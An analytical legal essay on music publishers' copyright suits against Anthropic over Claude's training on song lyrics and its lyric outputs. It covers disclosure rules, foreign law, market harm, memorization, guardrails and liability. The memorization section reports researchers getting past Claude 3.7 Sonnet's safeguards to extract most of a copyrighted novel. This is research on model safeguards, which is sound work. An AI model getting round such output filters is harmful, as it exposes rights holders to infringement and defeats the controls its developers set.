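### Disclosure of training data

NMPA wanted new law on records and labels because owners cannot sue over copying they do not know about. It asked that developers keep records for at least ten years of every work they use, including:

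- how much of it they used and for what purpose
- whether they had a licence and, if not, why not
- where they got it, and where their supplier got it
- who else received it

Owners could obtain these records without going to court. If a developer failed to keep them and its model produced something substantially similar to a protected work, courts would presume that the developer had trained on that work. AI-generated files would also carry metadata naming the system, its developer, its models and their training datasets. NMPA did not want developers to have to notify owners, because it feared this would imply that developers did not need permission.

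In its answer to Questions 15 and 16, Anthropic endorsed transparency but offered little of it. It pointed to its model card, a document describing a model's purpose, limits and training data, and to the published principles it uses to train Claude. It also argued that policymakers should address transparency in wider discussions of AI. It said a European proposal for a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted works used in training would be difficult or impossible to implement, partly because no complete registry of works exists and partly because the information may be confidential. The EU adopted a requirement for a summary of training content in its 2024 AI Act.

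Anthropic could have named the datasets and collections it downloaded, though it is right that it could not name the owner of every web page. A duty to record the source of each work would have covered the pirate libraries that later came to light in *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

### Foreign law

On Question 4, Anthropic told the Office that Israel, Singapore and South Korea have fair use laws, and that Israel's Ministry of Justice had found machine learning on copyrighted material lawful. It also cited exceptions for text and data mining, the use of software to analyse large collections of works, in Japan and the European Union. It warned that inconsistent rules could push AI development out of the United States. NMPA answered that consistency should never take priority over strong protection at home, and opposed any general exception for text and data mining. In its account, the exceptions differ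 considerably:

| Exception | Commercial use | Owner can opt out | Lawful access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, research and heritage bodies | No | No | Yes |
| EU, other users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | No | No |

NMPA argues that broad exceptions like these breach the Berne Convention, which allows exceptions to the right of reproduction only in "certain special cases". Foreign law also helps Anthropic less than its summary suggests. Developers relying on the EU's commercial exception must respect opt-outs, as Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote. All the exceptions except Japan's also require lawful access, which would make pirated books a problem.

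### Evidence of harm in the lyrics suit

The publishers first had to show harm when they sought a preliminary injunction to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics during the case. Judge Lee refused in March 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* explains that the judge found the request too broad, because it could have covered hundreds of thousands of works, including future acquisitions, and Anthropic had no clear way to identify them. The publishers also had to show harm that money could not repair, but they had no evidence of lost deals or worse terms in their existing licensing business, and the judge considered the harm to a future market for training licences speculative. Most of their evidence of reputational harm concerned Claude's outputs, which an agreement on guardrails already covered. The judge did not rule on fair use.

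The publishers came back with more evidence in March 2026. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), they allege all three kinds of loss:

- **Substitution.** Claude gives users lyrics that they could get from licensed services such as LyricFind and Musixmatch, and produces adaptations that compete with licensed ones.
- **Dilution.** Claude writes new lyrics that compete with human ones. An advertiser could ask it for a jingle instead of paying a songwriter.
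- **Lost licences.** The publishers have licensed works for training to several AI companies, including Udio and Klay Vision, and say Anthropic is undermining that market.

The first fits most easily within the fourth factor, and even Anthropic's 2023 test would cover it, but it depends on how often Claude actually gives people the lyrics. The third has to overcome the circularity problem, which no plaintiff did in *Bartz* or *Kadrey*.

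The publishers base their dilution argument partly on how streaming services pay rights holders. Suppose a service divides $1,000 among rights holders in proportion to plays. A publisher whose songs get 100 of 1,000 plays receives $100. If AI-generated songs then add 250 plays and the pool stays at $1,000, the publisher receives $80, even though its songs still get 100 plays.

The music organisations cite figures from the streaming service Deezer, which reported receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in November 2025, about 34% of its daily deliveries, up from 30,000 a day in September. But royalties depend on which tracks people play, not on how many are delivered. The figure also covers music from every AI generator, so it does not measure how many of the songs have lyrics by Claude. The brief's first argument is also about outputs, which in 2023 NMPA had wanted to keep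 out of the analysis.

Anthropic responds that the publishers cannot claim a market for training licences, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). On dilution, it quotes Universal Music Group, the parent of several plaintiffs, which told investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". This is good evidence about the present, since Universal had strong reason to notice falling royalties, but weaker evidence about the future. According to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026), the publishers replied in August that it is enough for harm to be likely if the use became widespread, and they pointed to AI-generated songs crowding streaming platforms and charts.

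At a daylong hearing on 21 October 2026, Judge Lee appeared open to Anthropic's defence, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a later hearing the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained of not getting clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue. Those categories matter for market harm because a copied lyric can replace the original, while a new song can only compete with it.

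## Lyrics in Claude's outputs and who is liable for them

Even if training Claude on the widower song was fair use, a copy of the song that Claude gives a user could still infringe. Anthropic accepted this in its answer to Questions 22 to 24, where it told the Copyright Office that the legality of specific outputs "is a distinct question" from training. It thought courts could handle outputs with existing tests such as substantial similarity, which depends on whether a later work takes too much of an earlier one's protected expression.

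Anthropic also said that users should not be able to make infringing outputs with Claude at all. It called its approach "copyright by design", by analogy with privacy by design, and listed these measures:

- removing duplicates from the training data
- filtering Claude's outputs
- training Claude on a constitution, a written set of principles that includes respect for copyright
- terms of use that forbid infringement
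- closing the accounts of repeat infringers

The comments give no figures for how well any of these measures work. Anthropic admitted that Claude is "not perfect" and that "determined parties" could evade the measures. But the lyrics suit, then twelve days old, alleged that people could get lyrics out of Claude simply by asking for them.

### Whether a model contains the songs it trained on

Memorization is a by-product of learning to predict the next word. A model gets little practice at predicting the widower song if it appears on one obscure web page, but if it appears on four hundred lyrics sites, the model may learn to continue from the first line to the last. Developers remove duplicates partly to prevent this. However, software that looks only for identical pages will miss most of the copies, because each lyrics site surrounds the song with different text.

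Anthropic told the Office that a model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and that these are "unprotectable facts" and not the content itself. In answer to Question 12, on whether anyone can measure how much a work contributes to an output, it said that general concepts may drive a model's behaviour more than memorization does. Its evidence was *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which Anthropic's researchers identified recognisable concepts inside a very small model. The paper is thin support for that claim, because a model can represent concepts and also memorize a song's lyrics. Anthropic accepted that a model could memorize portions of its training data in "more limited circumstances".

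NMPA started from the statutory definition of copies as objects from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated". It argued that if a model can produce a lyric, the model contains that lyric in some form. It cited studies in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered training data from language and image models. It also cited Anthropic's own work on tracing outputs to training data, which estimates how a model would change if one more copy of a document were added to the training set.

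That research bears directly on Question 12, but Anthropic left it out of its answer. Anthropic had little reason to omit it, because the researchers found that influence on an output was usually spread across many documents, which suggests that typical outputs do not come from memorizing a few. NMPA conceded that such methods only approximate what happens in a large model, and said that owners should not have to trace anything.

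Anthropic's point about parameters is weak, since a digital recording is also a file of numbers. NMPA's point supports a narrower conclusion than NMPA wanted, because being able to reproduce one song does not make a model a copy of the millions of works it cannot reproduce. In 2025 the Copyright Office took a position between the two. It thought copying a model's parameters could infringe the copyright in a work if the model had memorized substantial protected expression from that work, so whether copying the parameters infringes may differ from song to song.

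Later research fits that view. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that the largest models they tested had not memorized most books, but that one of Meta's Llama models had memorized the first Harry Potter novel and *1984* almost entirely. Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, got past Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and recovered about 96% of the same Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word. They recovered about 4% of it from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Anthropic can fairly say that these researchers were determined parties, but the text was still in the model, and a filter only keeps it from reaching the user.

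The American fair use rulings of 2025 did not depend on whether models retain copies of the works they were trained on. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models retained compressed copies of the authors' books, and still found the training fair. In *Kadrey*, the authors' expert could get Llama to reproduce no more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

A Munich court considered the memorization of song lyrics when GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos durch die Nacht". In a defence that resembled Anthropic's comments, OpenAI said that its models do not store particular texts and that users are responsible for what they prompt the models to write.

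On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments. It found that the models contained the lyrics, because simple requests produced them, and that fixing a work in a model's parameters is a reproduction even if nobody can locate the words there. The court also found that the exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because it covers copies made to analyse works, and memorizing a lyric goes beyond analysis. It held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the models, while the users had only asked simple questions.

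The Munich ruling was open to appeal. German law has no general fair use defence to excuse copying once a court has found it. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London had decided that an image model that does not store its training images is not an "infringing copy" of them under British law. The two courts applied different statutes to different evidence, and the London case did not involve a model reciting a work in full. The Munich case is still the closest any court has come to the facts of Concord I, and the court ruled against the developer on nearly every point.

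### The evidence for 499 songs

In their 2023 complaint, the publishers gave examples of Claude reproducing lyrics both when users asked for them and when users asked for something else. theguide.live's *AI firm Anthropic's motion to dismiss slammed by Universal, Concord and ABKCO* describes an example of the second kind, in which a prompt about Buddy Holly led Claude to write a song called "The Day the Music Died" with lines from Don McLean's "American Pie".

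By March 2026 the publishers said they had evidence that Claude had reproduced lyrics to all 499 songs in the suit. According to Concord Music Group's motion, Claude produced the lyrics verbatim or nearly verbatim when asked for them directly, and also reproduced lyrics in response to dozens of indirect requests. The publishers' linguistics expert, Robert Leonard, found that the outputs substantially matched the originals.

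This evidence comes from the publishers' own investigation. PayAuthors reports Anthropic's objection that the publishers' agents prompted many of the outputs, and Law360 reports that in December 2025 Anthropic was asking the court to order the publishers to hand over their investigators' prompts and results. The publishers answer that a defendant who delivers a copy to an investigator is as liable as one who delivers it to a customer, and they cite trial court decisions holding this.

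The objection carries some weight on damages and market harm, because 499 outputs to investigators do not show how many ordinary users asked Claude for lyrics. It carries less weight on whether Claude could produce the songs, because an investigator who asks for a song's lyrics by name is doing what any fan might do. Outputs from such requests are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement to the Office that its tools aim to stop users from "simply prompting Claude to regurgitate training data".

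The publishers say that Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued, while Anthropic says that it had long used them and later strengthened them. Both accounts could be partly true if the early guardrails were general ones that let lyrics through.

### The guardrails agreement

Anthropic has been legally required to maintain its guardrails since January 2025, when Judge Lee approved an agreement settling the part of the publishers' injunction request that dealt with outputs. Anthropic must keep the guardrails it already had on its current models and apply them to new ones, but it may change them as long as they do not become materially less effective. If the publishers find that Claude is still producing their lyrics, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate promptly and say how it will address the problem or why it will not. Either side can take an unresolved complaint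 to the court.

Anthropic admitted no liability in the agreement, which did not address training or give the publishers any money for earlier outputs. But the agreement made a voluntary measure from the comments enforceable in court, and later disputes suggest that something has changed. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in Concord II that a complaint about roughly 21,000 works did not contain "even a single example" of an infringing output. The publishers alleged that Claude still produces their lyrics.

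Judge Lee had that argument before her when she dismissed claims in Concord II on 4 November 2026, as Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports. Anthropic's motion had covered only the claims about outputs and copyright management information, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked her to dismiss one claim of direct infringement by torrenting. Neither had asked her to dismiss the torrenting or training claims as a whole. Anthropic is making a similar argument against the publisher BMG, which sued in March 2026 over 493 compositions. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026) says this motion concerns newer Claude models and is set for hearing in February 2027.

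Effective guardrails would produce a lack of examples, so that lack does not show that newer models no longer have the lyrics memorized, as the Harry Potter result illustrates. NMPA warned of this problem in 2023, saying that better filters might conceal more evidence of infringement in training.

The publishers also quote Amodei's testimony that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content because it's—it's against the law to do so". This hurts Anthropic because he spoke of what models output, whereas its comments had put the responsibility on the user. The testimony does not otherwise contradict the comments, in which Anthropic also said that Claude should not produce infringing text. As a statement of law it is too broad, since a model may lawfully quote two lines in a review, and an executive's opinion does not bind the court.

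### Volitional conduct

In answer to Question 25, Anthropic said that the person who entered the prompt will generally be responsible for the output. It based this on volitional conduct, meaning the act that directly causes the copying. Whoever performs that act is the direct infringer, even without knowledge or intent.

Anthropic cited *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004), decided by the federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia. LoopNet ran a website where estate agents posted property listings, and some agents uploaded photographs owned by CoStar. The court held that LoopNet had not directly infringed, because its system stored whatever users sent and the users had chosen the photographs.

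Anthropic's users choose what to request, but the lyrics come from training data that Anthropic selected. *CoStar* would fit well if a user had to paste the widower song into Claude before Claude could print it. The publishers base their argument on this difference. They cite Ninth Circuit decisions, which unlike *CoStar* bind Judge Lee, to argue that a company acts volitionally when it selects material for storage or transmission, or instigates the copying. They add that Anthropic's rule would punish users for "infringements they never requested and could not control".

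Anthropic's better argument is that building a system that can make a copy is different from making one. The user of a video recorder decides what to tape, and the manufacturer is not the direct infringer just because it designed the machine to record. The comparison is imperfect because Claude can reproduce lyrics it learned in training, while a video recorder is sold without any films in it.

Suppose one person asks Claude for the full lyrics to the widower song and gets all thirty lines. Another asks for a new song about a man who still sets the table for his late wife, and gets the same thirty lines under a new title. In the first case, Anthropic can reasonably argue that the user caused the copying by picking the song and asking for a copy. The publishers can just as reasonably argue that Anthropic kept the words available and delivered them.

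Anthropic's position is much weaker in the second case, where the user wanted something new and may never have heard the song. The Buddy Holly prompt was a request of this kind. Direct infringement doesn't require intent, so Anthropic's rule would make the user a direct infringer even if they had no way of recognising the song. The company that trained the model on that song would be liable, if at all, only for the user's infringement.

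Suppose the publisher's investigator made the first request. A publisher does not infringe its own copyright, so if the person who types the prompt is legally the one who makes the copy, nobody has infringed. This is why it matters so much to Anthropic who entered the prompts behind the publishers' evidence, and why the publishers need the court to find that Anthropic itself made the copies.

### The secondary claims

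Anthropic's comments listed three ways a provider could be secondarily liable for users' infringement: if it knows of the infringement and materially contributes to it (contributory liability), if it can control the infringement and profits directly from it (vicarious liability), or if it promotes its tool for infringing (inducement). Anthropic said that merely offering the service was not enough, citing *Sony v. Universal* (1984), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony, the maker of the Betamax video recorder, liable because the machine had substantial lawful uses. Claude also has many lawful uses, but Anthropic runs it and can see and block its outputs, whereas Sony had no further contact with a Betamax after selling it.

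The publishers pleaded the first two routes. In March 2025 Judge Lee dismissed both claims because the complaint did not identify any third party who had infringed. The publishers alleged only that users "might" ask for lyrics, and at the hearing they appeared to concede that they or their investigators had written at least some of the prompts in their examples, according to Loeb & Loeb. The judge did not decide whether an investigator's prompt could count. She accepted that the publishers had adequately alleged a direct financial benefit. Anthropic had not asked her to dismiss the claim of direct infringement.

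The publishers amended their complaint to allege that Anthropic had collected users' prompts and Claude's outputs while developing its guardrails, and in October 2025 Judge Lee let both claims proceed. She wrote that, on those allegations, Anthropic had "actual knowledge of specific acts of infringement by Claude users", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*. On vicarious liability, she relied on an allegation that Anthropic is paid when users ask for lyrics and again when Claude generates them, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee rejects Anthropic's motion to dismiss parts of Concord Music's complaint* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so the order did not establish what Anthropic knew. But the publishers were now using the development of the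 guardrails to argue that Anthropic knew of infringement, after Anthropic had presented those guardrails to the Copyright Office as evidence of care.

Six months later the publishers dropped both claims. PayAuthors reports that they did so the night before Anthropic filed its April 2026 brief, which still asked for judgment on them. The most likely reason is *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider whose customers pirated music. In March 2026 the Supreme Court held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, which is shown by inducing infringement or offering a service tailored to it. Knowing that customers infringe is not enough. The October 2025 order had relied on knowledge, so *Cox* removed most of the order's legal basis. The ruling also means that Anthropic's 2023 comments conceded broader liability than the law now imposes.

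By early April, the same publishers had already moved their contributory claim in Concord II from Anthropic to Amodei and his co-founder Benjamin Mann. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026) connects this change with evidence of what the two men intended. The contributory claim concerns torrenting, though, not lyrics that users request.

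*Cox* does not fully explain why the publishers dropped their vicarious liability claim, because the Supreme Court did not address vicarious liability. They may also have wanted to avoid a conflict with their main claim, that Anthropic made the copies. To win on secondary liability, they had to show that users were direct infringers, as Anthropic says. Without the secondary claims, the publishers have no other way to recover for outputs in Concord I if Judge Lee agrees with Anthropic about volition.

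The publishers could still use the outputs in the dispute over training. They argue that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* differ from their case because the authors who sued showed no infringing output, and in their August 2026 reply they argued that the lyrics Claude produces show why Anthropic copied them, according to PayAuthors.

### The October 2026 hearings

Judge Lee heard the summary judgment motions in San Jose on 21 October 2026. She had to deal with several kinds of output that raise different legal questions:

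| What the user asks for | What Claude returns | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A lyric by name | The lyric | Who made the copy |
| Something else, such as a new song | Lines from an existing lyric, perhaps mixed with new ones | Who made the copy, and whether the mixture is fair use |
| A new song | New words | Whether competition from it counts against training |

Law360 reports that Judge Lee thought "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use and asked how to "slice and dice" the case. This would be an odd argument for Anthropic to rely on, because it told the Copyright Office in 2023 that Claude's outputs do not simply "mash-up" existing text. The argument may also weaken, because the publishers rely on *Dr. Seuss v. ComicMix* (2020), in which the Ninth Circuit rejected a fair use defence for a book that combined Dr. Seuss with *Star Trek*. That decision binds Judge Lee, although a few borrowed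 lines in a long new lyric would be easier to defend than ComicMix's close copying of Seuss's pages.

The categories came up again on 30 October, when the judge called the lack of clear answers about them an "overarching concern", Law360 reports. Anthropic has a reason to want them considered together, since most of what Claude writes has nothing to do with lyrics. The publishers would rather she consider only the first row of the table, where they have an example for every song. She could also rule on training and leave some of the outputs to a jury.

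As of early December 2026, Judge Lee had not published a decision on either side's motion.
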